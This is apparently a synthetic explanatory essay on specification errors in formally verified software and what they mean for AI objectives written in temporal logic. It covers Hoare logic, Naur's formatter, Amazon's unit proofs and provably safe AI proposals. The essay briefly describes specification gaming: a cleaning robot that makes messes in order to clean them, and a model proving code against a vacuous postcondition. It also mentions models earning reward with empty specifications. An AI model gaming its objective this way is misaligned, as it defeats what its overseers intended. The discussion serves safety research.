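# Specification errors in formally verified software and what they imply for AI objectives written in logic

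## What a proof of correctness covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification is the practice of proving, with a mathematical argument that a computer can check, that a program does what a written specification requires. Testing, the usual way to gain confidence in software, covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers all of them. Proofs take a lot of work, and the first correctness proofs for an operating system kernel took around 20 person-years, according to *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020). Verified programs have still had bugs, and explaining them requires looking at what a proof of correctness is about. The explanation also matters for the hope that writing an AI system's objective in logic would keep the objective from being the wrong one.

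A verification involves an executable program, a specification, a proof and a proof checker. The specification states in a mathematical language what the program may and must do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls it a representation of the intent in a formal language. The intent is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, that ends in the statement that the program meets the specification. The proof checker is another program, which accepts the proof only if every step follows. It receives the program, the specification and the proof as inputs, but not the intent.

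### Preconditions and postconditions

A common form of specification has two parts. A precondition states what must be true of the input before the program starts, and a postcondition states what must be true of the result. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation for this pair, which programmers now usually write as {P} program {Q}. It means that if P holds before the program starts, Q holds when it finishes.

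Hoare's example divides a whole number x by a whole number y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, as long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, and q ends at 3. The only precondition is that x and y are non-negative, and the postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y.

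The proof relies on the equation x = r + y × q, which holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the equation still holds after any number of passes. The loop stops only when r < y. Both clauses therefore follow for every x and y, without anyone having to run the program.

If y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged and the loop never stops, yet the proof is still sound. Hoare stated that his notation describes a program's results "provided that the program successfully terminates", so the proof doesn't cover a run that never finishes. Showing that the program terminates takes a separate proof. Hoare said the property he had proved was necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

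### Behaviours intended, permitted and shown

Let a behaviour be an input together with the output it leads to. (For a server, which is supposed to run indefinitely, a behaviour would be a whole history of events, and the argument is the same.) Let I be the set of behaviours that people intend, S the set that the specification permits, and C the set that the program shows. A proof of correctness establishes that C ⊆ S, meaning that the specification permits everything the program does, whereas the user wants C ⊆ I.

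When a proved program does something unwanted, that behaviour lies in C but outside I. If it also lies in S, the specification permits something nobody intended. If it lies outside S, then C ⊆ S is false on this machine despite the proof, so something the proof rests on must be false too, such as an assumption about the hardware or the checker. Hoare's division by zero does not violate C ⊆ S, because a run that never ends contributes no pair to C.

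A program can still be correct when its specification extends outside I. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark built from competitive programming problems, contains a case in which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search and proved it against a postcondition requiring only that the result have two entries. The program passed every functional test, but the proof gave no reason to think it was correct, because the same postcondition could be proved for any program that returned two numbers.

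### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Suppose someone wants a program that takes a list of numbers and gives back the same numbers in ascending order. A first attempt at a specification might allow any list as input and require that each element of the result be no greater than the next. With r for the result and n for its length, the postcondition reads

r[i] ≤ r[i+1] for every i from 1 to n − 1.

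Here is a program: whatever the input, return the empty list.

The proof is short. For any input, the result is the empty list. The postcondition concerns neighbouring elements of the result, and the empty list has none, so it satisfies the postcondition. Software Foundations' *Sort*, a textbook chapter on verified sorting, includes "the empty list is sorted" as one of the three rules that define sortedness. The rule is necessary because a correct program must return an empty list when it receives one.

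For the input [3, 1, 2], I contains only [1, 2, 3]. S contains every ascending list, including [1, 2, 3], [7], [0, 0, 0] and [ ]. The program's C contains [ ], which is in S but not in I. The proof is valid, but the program returns the wrong result for every input except the empty list.

Some plausible patches to the specification still allow wrong results. If it also requires the result to be as long as the input, a program can return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2]. If every element of the result must also occur in the input, the program can return [1, 1, 1]. If every element of the input must occur in the result as well, only the right answer remains for [3, 1, 2], but a program can still return [1, 3, 3] for [3, 1, 1]. Requiring the result to be a permutation of the input rules out all these errors. *Loop invariants* (2012) explains this as having the same elements, each occurring the same number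 of times. Both that paper and the textbook chapter specify sorting with two clauses, order and permutation.

The permutation clause was a missing clause: an intended property that no part of the specification mentions. Each clause of a postcondition strikes some behaviours out of the permitted set, so leaving one out leaves more behaviours in. A missing clause therefore always enlarges S. (If the remaining clauses already implied the property, nothing was missing.)

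A wrong clause is a part of the specification that differs from what people intended, and it can add to S, remove from it, or do both. If the comparison in the repaired sorting specification stops one pair too early, S grows, and [1, 3, 2] becomes an acceptable answer. If < replaces ≤, S shrinks. No result is then acceptable for the input [2, 2], so no program can meet the specification, and whoever attempts the proof will get stuck and notice. If ≥ replaces ≤, S loses [1, 2, 3] and gains [3, 2, 1], and a program that sorts in descending order can be proved correct.

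Preconditions work in the opposite direction. A precondition that is too strict enlarges S, because the specification requires nothing on inputs that violate it. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models write specifications, is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. One faulty specification for this task requires the array to be strictly increasing. The array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid input but violates that precondition, so a program proved against this specification may return anything for it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter, whose precondition is too strong and whose postcondition is too weak. The verifier accepted it, along with another specification whose whole postcondition was "true".

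The distinction between wrong and missing requirements is old. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, traces erroneous behaviour either to a situation that people misunderstood or expressed incorrectly, or to one that the requirements do not mention.

Even the two-clause sorting specification sets no limit on time or memory. It permits a program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. A list of 20 elements has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, which could take 77 years to try at a billion a second. The textbook chapter comments on the time and memory its own sorting program uses, but says it will not prove anything about them.

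According to the chapter, one cannot prove that a specification is the right one. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, and does this for sortedness by comparing neighbours in one version and all pairs in the other. This is a fair check against a slip in writing down "ascending", but it would not help someone who had forgotten the permutation clause, because both versions would omit it and could still be proved equivalent.

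### From the specification to the world

The user of a sorting program cares about the list itself. A lot of software matters for what it brings about outside the computer, and there the specification stands a step further from the intention. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out that step in the 1990s for requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, separate what people want to be true of the environment (the requirement, R) from what is true of it whatever the machine does (E). The specification, S, describes the machine's behaviour at the points where it touches the environment. Statements of the kind E are domain assumptions in the vocabulary of their later paper of 1997, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* sets out for students. The developer has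 to find an S such that

E, S ⊢ R

or in words, such that the domain assumptions together with the specification entail the requirement.

Jackson and Zave give the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments, but the computer cannot detect an entry. It receives a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier or drops a coin into the slot, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. So the specification has to be written in terms of pushes, coins and locks, and facts about the turnstile have to connect these to entries and payments. Every entry follows a push, nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping keeps pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. From these facts Jackson and Zave derive a rule that the software must lock the barrier in less than 760 milliseconds once the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

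Suppose the damping wears out, so that a second visitor can follow the first within half a second. Software that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, and any proof of that is still valid, but people can get in without paying.

The requirement can also be too weak. A turnstile that stays permanently locked never admits more people than have paid. A separate requirement, that the machine should not keep out anyone who has paid, rules this out, and Jackson and Zave derive from it a duty to unlock within 250 milliseconds. Without that requirement, the locked turnstile would meet its specification but be useless, like the program that returns an empty list.

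So a complete argument that the zoo gets what it wants must show that the program meets S, that E and S entail R, that E is true, and that R captures the intention. Most verification projects prove only that the program meets S. Jackson and Zave describe their own derivation of R from E and S as somewhat too informal to be a proof. Checking E requires timing the actual turnstile, and only the zoo can say whether R is what it wanted.

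### What has to be right besides the proof

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the proof to guarantee anything. "Trusted" means relied on without proof. Ringer and colleagues trace the concept to 1981 work on computer security. For verified software, they include formal models of components, such as a mathematical description of a processor; components with no formal model, such as the operating system; and the tools that check the proof. The specification also belongs there, for the reasons the sorting example gives.

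An environment assumption is a statement about hardware, network, operating system or users that a proof takes for granted. Even a proof about addition can depend on one. Hoare considered a computer whose largest number is 3. If a program adds 1 to 3, then depending on the machine's design, the operation has no result and the program never completes, the result stays at 3, or the result wraps round to 0. Hoare's basic laws of arithmetic hold on all of these machines, but a proof that uses a law about overflow holds only on machines that obey that law.

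Few systems consist entirely of proved code. The part that the proof covers is called the verified core, and the unproved code that connects it to the operating system, disk or network is called the shim layer. Systems have a shim layer partly because of the limits of proof assistants, the interactive programs in which people build and check many of these proofs. A proof assistant such as Coq can run a verified function, but slowly, and, as Ringer and colleagues note, it does not directly support input and output. Developers therefore translate the function into an ordinary language such as OCaml, a step called extraction, and fit the result into a larger program. The translator, the OCaml compiler and the surrounding code then become part of the trusted computing base.

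The proof tools are probably the part that designers have worked hardest to keep small. In a proof assistant of the kind Ringer and colleagues survey, elaborate search procedures may help find a proof, but a small kernel checks every step of it, so a bug in the search cannot get a false theorem accepted. One group set out in 2003 to see how small a practical checker could be, and wrote one in fewer than 2,700 lines of code. Verus, the tool behind *Verus-SpecGym*, instead passes the logical conditions to an automatic solver called Z3. Z3 is a much larger program, and it has to be correct for its results to be trusted.

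The sorting program can therefore be proved correct and still go wrong because of an error in any of five places.

| Where the error is | How sorting goes wrong | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clause | The specification has ≥ for ≤, and the program sorts downwards | S reaches outside I |
| Missing clause | Nothing ties the result to the input's elements, and the program returns an empty list | S reaches outside I |
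| Environment assumption | The proof treats memory as unlimited, and a long list exhausts it | C leaves S on the real machine |
| Shim layer | The code that reads the list from a file drops the last line | The core stays within S, the whole system does not |
| Proof tools | A defect in the checker lets a false step through | C was never within S |

Further proof can reduce how much unverified code developers have to trust. A verified compiler can replace an unverified one, and a shim layer can shrink as the verified core grows. In 1969 Hoare looked forward to proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware together, which would leave the reliability of the electronics as the only limit on confidence. He made this conditional on someone being able to state the user's intentions rigorously. Hoare (2009) wrote more bluntly in *Retrospective* that "verification cannot protect against errors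 in the specification itself."

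## The hope that logic removes misspecification from AI objectives

Many AI systems learn from an objective that serves as a specification. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's control software, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for what follows. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward. The designer writes the reward function, which assigns the numbers.

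A reward function can fail to capture what its designer intended, just as the sorting specification did. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, repeat the example of an office robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up. The robot may learn to make a mess first and then clean it. Satisfying the written objective in a way that defeats its intention is called specification gaming. Most known cases were discovered only after a system had found the shortcut, according to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026).

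Sometimes no sensible reward captures the designer's intention. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with two routes to a goal. The first always passes through a bad state once, say by bumping a table. On the second, the agent has probability p of entering a bad state and staying there forever, and otherwise avoids bad states. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the second route is right for every p below 1.

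Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and both are multiplied by 0.8 for each step of delay. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent prefer the second route. If p is 0.3, no value of r does. Being stuck forever counts as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 bad steps after discounting, so the second route averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 bad steps and the first has 1. Increasing the penalty therefore only strengthens the agent's preference for the first route. The reward depends on the expected discounted number of bad steps, but the designer cares about the probability of having none.

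### The charger task as a formula

A logical objective is a goal for an AI agent written as a formula, usually in temporal logic, in place of a hand-written numerical reward. Temporal logic extends "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with operators about time, such as ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always". Take a cleaning robot with the task "reach the charger, never enter the wet area". With c for "the robot is at the charger" and w for "the robot is in the wet area", the formula is

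◇c ∧ □¬w

or in words, eventually c, and always not w.

Even this short sentence can be formalised in more than one way. For tasks of this kind, Littman and colleagues use ¬w U c, where U means "until", which lets the robot drive into the wet area once it has reached the charger. For a robot arm that has to reach a point and avoid obstacles, Li and colleagues use the pattern ◇□c ∧ □¬w, which here would also require the robot to stay at the charger. A robot that touches the charger and drives off satisfies the first two formulas but not the third. If the robot was meant to charge fully, the first two are missing a clause.

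The labelling function decides which propositions are true in a given state. Here it could be a few lines of code that make c true when the robot is within 0.2 metres of the charger and w true when it is inside a region marked on a map. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) presents SPECTRL, a tool that lets the user define propositions with any true-or-false functions of the state. The formula does not restrict which functions the user chooses. If the water spreads beyond the mapped region, w stays false when the robot is in the water outside that region. A robot that parks 19 centimetres short of the charger makes c true without charging.

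Next, software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels one step at a time. Three states are enough for the charger task: searching, arrived and failed. The automaton starts in searching. Any step on which w is true sends it to failed, where it stays. A step on which c is true and w is false moves it from searching to arrived. On all other steps it stays where it is. The run satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in arrived.

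The automaton serves as memory, which is needed because the robot's position alone does not show whether it crossed the wet area earlier. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the agent the automaton's state along with the physical state, so the policy can depend on both. Memory also solves the problem of the two routes, since the reward can penalise only the first bump.

The simplest reward is 1 for a run that ends in arrived and 0 for any other. Its average is the probability of satisfying the formula, which is what *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) sets out to maximise. But an untrained agent would earn 0 on nearly every attempt and have little to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore compute a robustness degree, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. "Eventually" becomes a maximum over time, while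 "always" and "and" become minimums. If d_c is the distance to the charger and d_w the distance to the edge of the wet area, counted as negative inside it, the reward for the charger task is

ρ = min( max over t of (0.2 − d_c(t)), min over t of d_w(t) ).

Suppose a run has three moments. The robot is 3, 1.5 and 0.1 metres from the charger at those moments, and 1, 0.4 and 0.8 metres from the wet area. The maximum is 0.1 and the minimum is 0.4, so ρ is 0.1 and the run satisfies the formula. If the robot goes 0.3 metres into the wet area at the middle moment, ρ drops to −0.3. If it never leaves its starting point, ρ is −2.8.

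SPECTRL combines the automaton with a number of this kind and adds partial credit for finished subtasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when some path through the automaton earns it a positive reward, and that partial credit never ranks a worse run above a better one. The designer no longer has to balance weights by hand, which eliminates a whole class of mistakes. But these theorems only relate the reward to the formula, much as a correctness proof relates a program to its specification. They do not cover the choice of formula or the labelling function.

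When outcomes are random, training on robustness can favour a policy that sometimes violates the formula over one that never does. Suppose one policy always clears the wet area by 5 centimetres and earns 0.05. Another earns 0.15 nine times in ten, but one time in ten it violates the formula by cutting 10 centimetres into the wet area and earns −0.1. The second policy has the higher average, 0.125, so training favours it. Jothimurugan and colleagues' guarantee that their reward shaping preserves the best policy covers only environments where actions have fixed outcomes. For random environments, they report that it works well in practice.

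### What the robotics papers claim and concede

Li and colleagues tested an objective written in logic on a Baxter robot that had to put a slice of bread in a toaster. Their formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot, and to keep the gripper closed until it got there and open afterwards. The policy trained on the formula succeeded in all 10 trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward with three tuned weights never learned when to open the gripper.

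In simulation, a well-tuned hand-written reward did about as well as the formula when the arm had to reach one goal, but much worse when it had to visit three goals in order. Li and colleagues scored all the simulated policies by the formula's own robustness degree, so the scores could not have shown whether the formula matched what was intended. The toaster task is better evidence of that, because an onlooker can see whether the bread went in.

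Li and colleagues still had to rescale the parts of the formula by hand. The gripper's opening runs from 0 to 100 while other parts measure distances, and an agent may focus only on whichever part varies over the larger range. They left automatic rescaling to future work.

SPECTRL reached a success rate of at least 97% on every task in its benchmark, which covered simulated navigation and a pole-balancing problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that it learns a policy that "tries to best satisfy the user intent", but they measured how often the policy satisfied the formula. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, likewise begin by asking whether a reward correctly captures the users' intentions, and propose temporal logic as the way to specify the task.

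Littman and colleagues call ordinary temporal logic "too unforgiving" for learning. If the requirement is "always stay dry" with no end date, a policy with no chance of getting wet satisfies it with probability 1, while a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of getting wet at every step satisfies it with probability 0. A learning agent can't reliably tell the two apart in any fixed number of trials. To solve this, they let each temporal operator expire at random. At one setting they use, "always" covers ten steps on average. The agent can then learn the task, but it learns a weaker requirement than a reader would infer from the word "always".

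Recent work on logical objectives uses richer languages. *Do It for HER* (2026) specifies rewards in first-order temporal logic, which can express statements about every object of some kind, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a logic for measured quantities that change over time. A richer language lets designers state more of what they want, but they still have to think of what to include.

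### Proofs of safety for powerful AI

The larger hope concerns AI systems that could outwit their testers. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) so that it provably meets requirements written by humans. They say this is the only path that guarantees control, because no matter how intelligent a system is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". Under their proposal, hardware would run only code that came with a proof.

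"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) divides the work into finding the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. It describes the last two as the really hard steps. Humans would still be responsible for the specification, with AI helping to make sure that it includes all desirable properties. The paper puts off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and proposes starting with easier ones. One is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which the paper describes as quite easy to write formally. But a stolen password is still a valid credential, so a system could meet this requirement and let a thief in.

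*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model supplies the domain assumptions E and the safety specification is the requirement R.

They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would completely encode everything humans might want in all contexts. A level 4 specification is written in logic and relies on neural networks to link human concepts to physical states. Those networks would be a learned labelling function.

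Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it is hard to specify a goal "without leaving a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended". They add that "harm" is vague, with edge cases that people dispute. A measurable stand-in for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the stand-in, so a specification may have to be very accurate to stay reliable.

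The world model can also be wrong. They calculate that if its probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound is about 37% when ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000.

They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety has to formalise what the system should optimise, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make the specification right. Two of their other arguments give logic a more definite advantage. A safety specification can be fully satisfied, which reduces the incentive to keep optimising, while an unbounded reward always leaves more to gain. Specifying a whole system can also be easier than specifying its parts. For example, people can formalise "the car does not collide" without formalising what counts as recognising a pedestrian.

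They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains a language model to write specifications, shows one way this can go wrong. An empty specification such as "ensures true" passes the verifier, so it could earn more reward than a serious attempt that failed. *SpecRL* therefore gives empty specifications zero reward, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer them.

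### Smith and Fetzer on what a proof is about

Doubts about what proof can guarantee are older than any of these proposals. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that there is no reason to think a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. The designers' model of the world left out lunar reflections, so a specification written in terms of that model would have left them out too.

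Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a model always stands between a computer and the world. Designers write both the program and the specification in the model's terms, and a proof shows that the two agree. It does not show that the model fits the world, and Smith said no theory existed for that relationship. He wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

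Smith added that a specification can fail to capture what people intended even when the model is adequate. Someone ordering a refrigerator might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a limit on power and a volume. That specification would allow a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens, and would reject a good one if the customer had left a toaster running inside. He considered specifications "just as subject to bugs and design errors" as programs. Still, he valued attempting a proof, because it forces people to spell out their model and often uncovers mistakes.

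The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a running program is a physical process. Knowledge of physical processes rests on experience, so he concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform. He was disputing Hoare's statement that one can in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program purely by deduction from its text.

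Ten verification researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said it attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised one. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he had argued only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

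Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) reviews the calmer replies. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) held that a physical logic gate is so close to its mathematical description that the gap hardly matters, and they treated verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell regarded a proof as evidence that certain kinds of error are absent. Barwise himself thought the trouble came from confusing a model with the thing it models. He argued that all applied mathematics runs this risk, but that models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and know how they work.

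In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gives a shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any real program meets it. This answers the claim, but it uses the same empty specification that *SpecRL* had to penalise.

The defence that Barwise and the others gave works well for logic gates, but it is much weaker for a logical objective, whose propositions are about things like wet floors or harm to people. Nobody designed these things, and nobody has a model of them as good as the model of a gate.

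### Three hypotheses and what they predict

The charger formula got rid of the hand-balanced weights, but errors could still enter through the choice of formula, the labelling function and the robot's map. Relocated misspecification is a mismatch that a formal method moves from one part of a system to another without removing it. Three hypotheses differ on how much of this to expect. The removal hypothesis is that writing the objective in logic eliminates misspecification. The reduction hypothesis is that it moves some misspecification and leaves less in total. The displacement hypothesis is that it moves misspecification and leaves just as much.

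Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to claiming that logic removes misspecification when they speak of fully specifying all desirable properties. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that what is specified can differ from what is intended, so they are better read as arguing that logic reduces misspecification. Smith's remark that specifications are as prone to error as programs suggests that logic moves misspecification elsewhere, though his praise for the attempt at proof does not.

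Verified software can put these views to a test, because people there have already replaced informal aims with logical specifications. (Whether the results carry over to AI agents is a further question.)

| Hypothesis | Where bugs in verified software should turn up | How many there should be |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | In assumptions about the machine, in unproved code and in the proof tools, but not in the specification | Almost none that trace back to a wrong or missing clause |
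| Reduction | In the specification, the environment assumptions and the shim layer, and hardly ever in the verified core | Clearly fewer in total than in comparable unverified software |
| Displacement | In the same places as under reduction | About as many in total as in comparable unverified software |

A few well-documented specification errors in carefully verified systems would refute the removal hypothesis. Deciding between reduction and displacement requires counting bugs. Suppose an unverified file server has 40 known bugs, 35 of them in its core, and a verified server that does the same job has none in its core and 12 around it. That would favour reduction, even though every remaining bug lies in the specification, the assumptions or the shim layer. If the verified server had 40 bugs around its core, that would favour displacement.

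The comparison is fair only if people have searched both servers equally hard. Verified systems tend to be small research projects with few users, so they may have few reported bugs only because few people have looked for them.

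## Specifications that state the wrong thing

Published specifications have contained wrong clauses since the early days of program proof. Susan Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz described a dozen cases of errors or confusing points in published algorithms and proofs, many of which served as teaching examples, in a paper that forms the appendix to Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976). Once they knew what kinds to expect, they kept finding errors in their ordinary reading without searching for them.

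One case was a program that a 1969 doctoral thesis had used to demonstrate an automatic verifier. The program tests whether a number A, which is at least 2, is prime. It divides A by 2, 3, 4 and so on, keeps the current divisor in a variable I, and stops when a division leaves no remainder. It sets a flag J to 0 if A is prime and to 1 if it isn't. The postcondition had two clauses: if J is 0, then no number from 2 to A − 1 divides A, and if J is 1, then I divides A.

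The second clause is wrong, because 1 divides every number. A program that sets both I and J to 1, and so declares every number composite, meets the specification. So does a program that sets J to 2, since neither clause then applies. The original program was correct, so running it would not have revealed the error in the specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz pointed out that the proof never uses the precondition that A is at least 2, which is a clue to the error. They thought someone proving the program by hand would probably notice the unused assumption, but someone who left the proof to a machine might not.

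Gerhart had made a mistake of her own in her thesis, where she proved the correctness of a program that generates magic squares. Her specification required an N-by-N matrix in which every row, every column and both main diagonals have the same sum. Absorbed in a difficult proof, she had forgotten to require that the entries be the numbers from 1 to N², so a matrix of zeros meets the specification. She and Yelowitz learned of the gap from a story about a professor who set the same incomplete description as an exercise and had a student hand in a program that filled the matrix with zeros. Their recommendations include an "absurd program test", in which one looks for the shortest program that meets a specification.

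### Naur's text formatter

The best-known case in their collection is a program that Peter Naur published in 1969 with a proof of its correctness. It rearranges words separated by blanks or line breaks into lines, each filled as far as possible without exceeding a maximum length. John Goodenough and Gerhart later found seven errors in it, ranging from minor to serious. For example, the program held each word in a buffer until a blank or line break followed, so a text that ended in a letter lost its last word.

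Naur's argument relied on the assertion that a blank or line break always comes just before the word in the buffer. That is false at the start of a text that begins with a word, and his problem statement did not rule out such a text. It also did not specify what to do with two blanks in a row or how a text ends. In 1971 Ralph London corrected one error and proved several properties of the corrected program, including that the words it outputs are output properly. He did not prove that it outputs all the words, and his version could still lose the last one.

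Goodenough and Gerhart also wrote a much more careful problem statement in English. In 1985 Bertrand Meyer found six of the seven kinds of flaw on his list in that statement, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of his article of the same name. For instance, when the input contains an error, the output should match the input up to the point of the error, but the statement does not specify whether that point is the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word. Meyer recommended writing a mathematical specification first and deriving a short English one from it, because the notation makes people ask questions they might otherwise miss.

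Naur and London wrote their proofs for human readers. A proof checker would have rejected Naur's false assertion, and today's tools prevent many such errors. They do not protect against the error in the second clause of the prime test, because the program does satisfy that clause.

### Amazon's unit proofs

In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for both kinds of error in aws-c-common, a C library that Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains and has verified. The library provides basic data structures to other AWS software, including an encryption kit. Its 169 "unit proofs" cover more than 20,000 lines of code. A unit proof is a short C program that sets up an arbitrary input, assumes a precondition, calls one function and asserts a postcondition. A tool called CBMC then searches for an input that satisfies the assumptions but makes the code violate an assertion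 or misuse memory.

CBMC covers every input up to a size limit, so its results are weaker than a proof for all inputs, but a wrong clause in the specification has the same effect on both.

Over a year, Priya and colleagues moved all 169 unit proofs to SeaHorn, a tool of the same type as CBMC. They moved 153 to KLEE, which explores a program's paths with symbols in place of concrete inputs, and 146 to a fuzzer, which tries random inputs. They report no new bugs in the library, but they list six errors in the specifications. (Their appendix adds a fault in the library's own code. A function that tests whether a stretch of memory contains only zeros reads it in a way that the C standard leaves undefined, and can wrongly answer no. CBMC had never seen that code, because Amazon's proofs substituted another version. Priya and colleagues do not know whether the fault affects the software in use.)

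The error with the largest consequences concerned byte buffers. A byte buffer has a pointer to memory, a capacity (the number of bytes reserved) and a length (the number in use). Its invariant, a condition that holds before and after every operation, should allow a null pointer only when the capacity is 0, but it was written to test the length instead. It therefore accepted a buffer with a capacity of 16, a length of 0 and no memory.

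The error went unnoticed for at least two years. Every genuine buffer also satisfies the weaker condition, so no unit test failed, and other preconditions in Amazon's proofs ensured that the memory always existed. Priya and colleagues had first modelled memory allocation as always succeeding, and a check for unreachable assertions gave warnings. When they changed the model so that allocation could fail, one of the unit proofs failed, and the counterexample led them to the error in the invariant.

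Amazon corrected it. The episode also raised the question of how proofs in general should model memory allocation. Amazon then reviewed all its CBMC proofs and found and fixed many other problems.

Another error was in the unit proof for a function that swaps two entries of a priority queue. In simplified form, the proof checked an assertion only if a number a was less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. If b is 20, a would have to be both below 15 and at least 25, which is impossible. Someone had written "and" instead of "or", so the assertion never ran and CBMC found no violation of it.

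Amazon used coverage reports, which list the lines that a proof exercises, to guard against this. The report for this proof showed that the proof never reached the assertion, but nobody seems to have noticed for at least two years. Priya and colleagues explain that such reports have no clear threshold for passing, since some lines stay unreached for good reasons. Their check for unreachable assertions exposed the error, which Amazon had not fixed when they published.

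The third case involves a stand-in, a simpler function that approximates one the code calls, which engineers often use to keep a proof manageable. Amazon's proof about stepping through a hash table used a stand-in for the function that deletes an entry, but the stand-in failed to lower the table's entry count. This error hid a missing assumption. The proof started from a table with arbitrary contents, and nothing required the recorded count to match the number of occupied slots, so a table could hold five entries and record three. Deleting all five with the real function would take the count to −2, which is impossible, but the stand-in left the count at 3, so the proof succeeded.

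Priya and colleagues found both errors when they put the real function back to get a more precise proof. They give the line missing from the stand-in but do not report what Amazon did about it.

Fixing a specification can also introduce a new error. One unit proof covered a function that multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large for 64 bits. The assertion tested whether *adding* the numbers would give too large a result. If both are 2³², the product is too large but the sum isn't. CBMC took too long to check the full range, so Amazon's engineers had restricted one of the numbers to 0 or the largest possible value, and the wrong assertion happens to hold for those two values. SeaHorn could handle the full range and found a counterexample. Amazon then changed the assertion to use a built-in overflow test. But when engineers compile the library for CBMC, the same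 built-in test replaces the multiplication function, so the corrected proof no longer checks any code that the library runs.

The other two errors were in a helper function, which treated an empty string and an empty buffer as different, and in a precondition, which used the validity check for the wrong type of string. A compiler warning revealed the precondition error.

These findings rule out the removal hypothesis, which predicted almost no wrong clauses in verified software. They don't show whether reduction or displacement is correct, because nobody examined a comparable unverified library as closely. They do show that specification errors and software failures need to be counted separately. As far as Priya and colleagues could tell, none of the six errors had allowed a faulty function to pass verification. But the proofs gave less protection than Amazon believed, and would still have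 passed if someone had later broken the code in a way the faulty specifications didn't exclude.

### The libcrux dispute

A 2026 dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux shows both kinds of problem in one product. Cryspen, which sells high-assurance software, writes libcrux in Rust and has verified parts of it. Its main critic, Symbolic Software, is a cryptography consultancy that sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But anyone can check much of what it reported, because it consists of arithmetic and public code.

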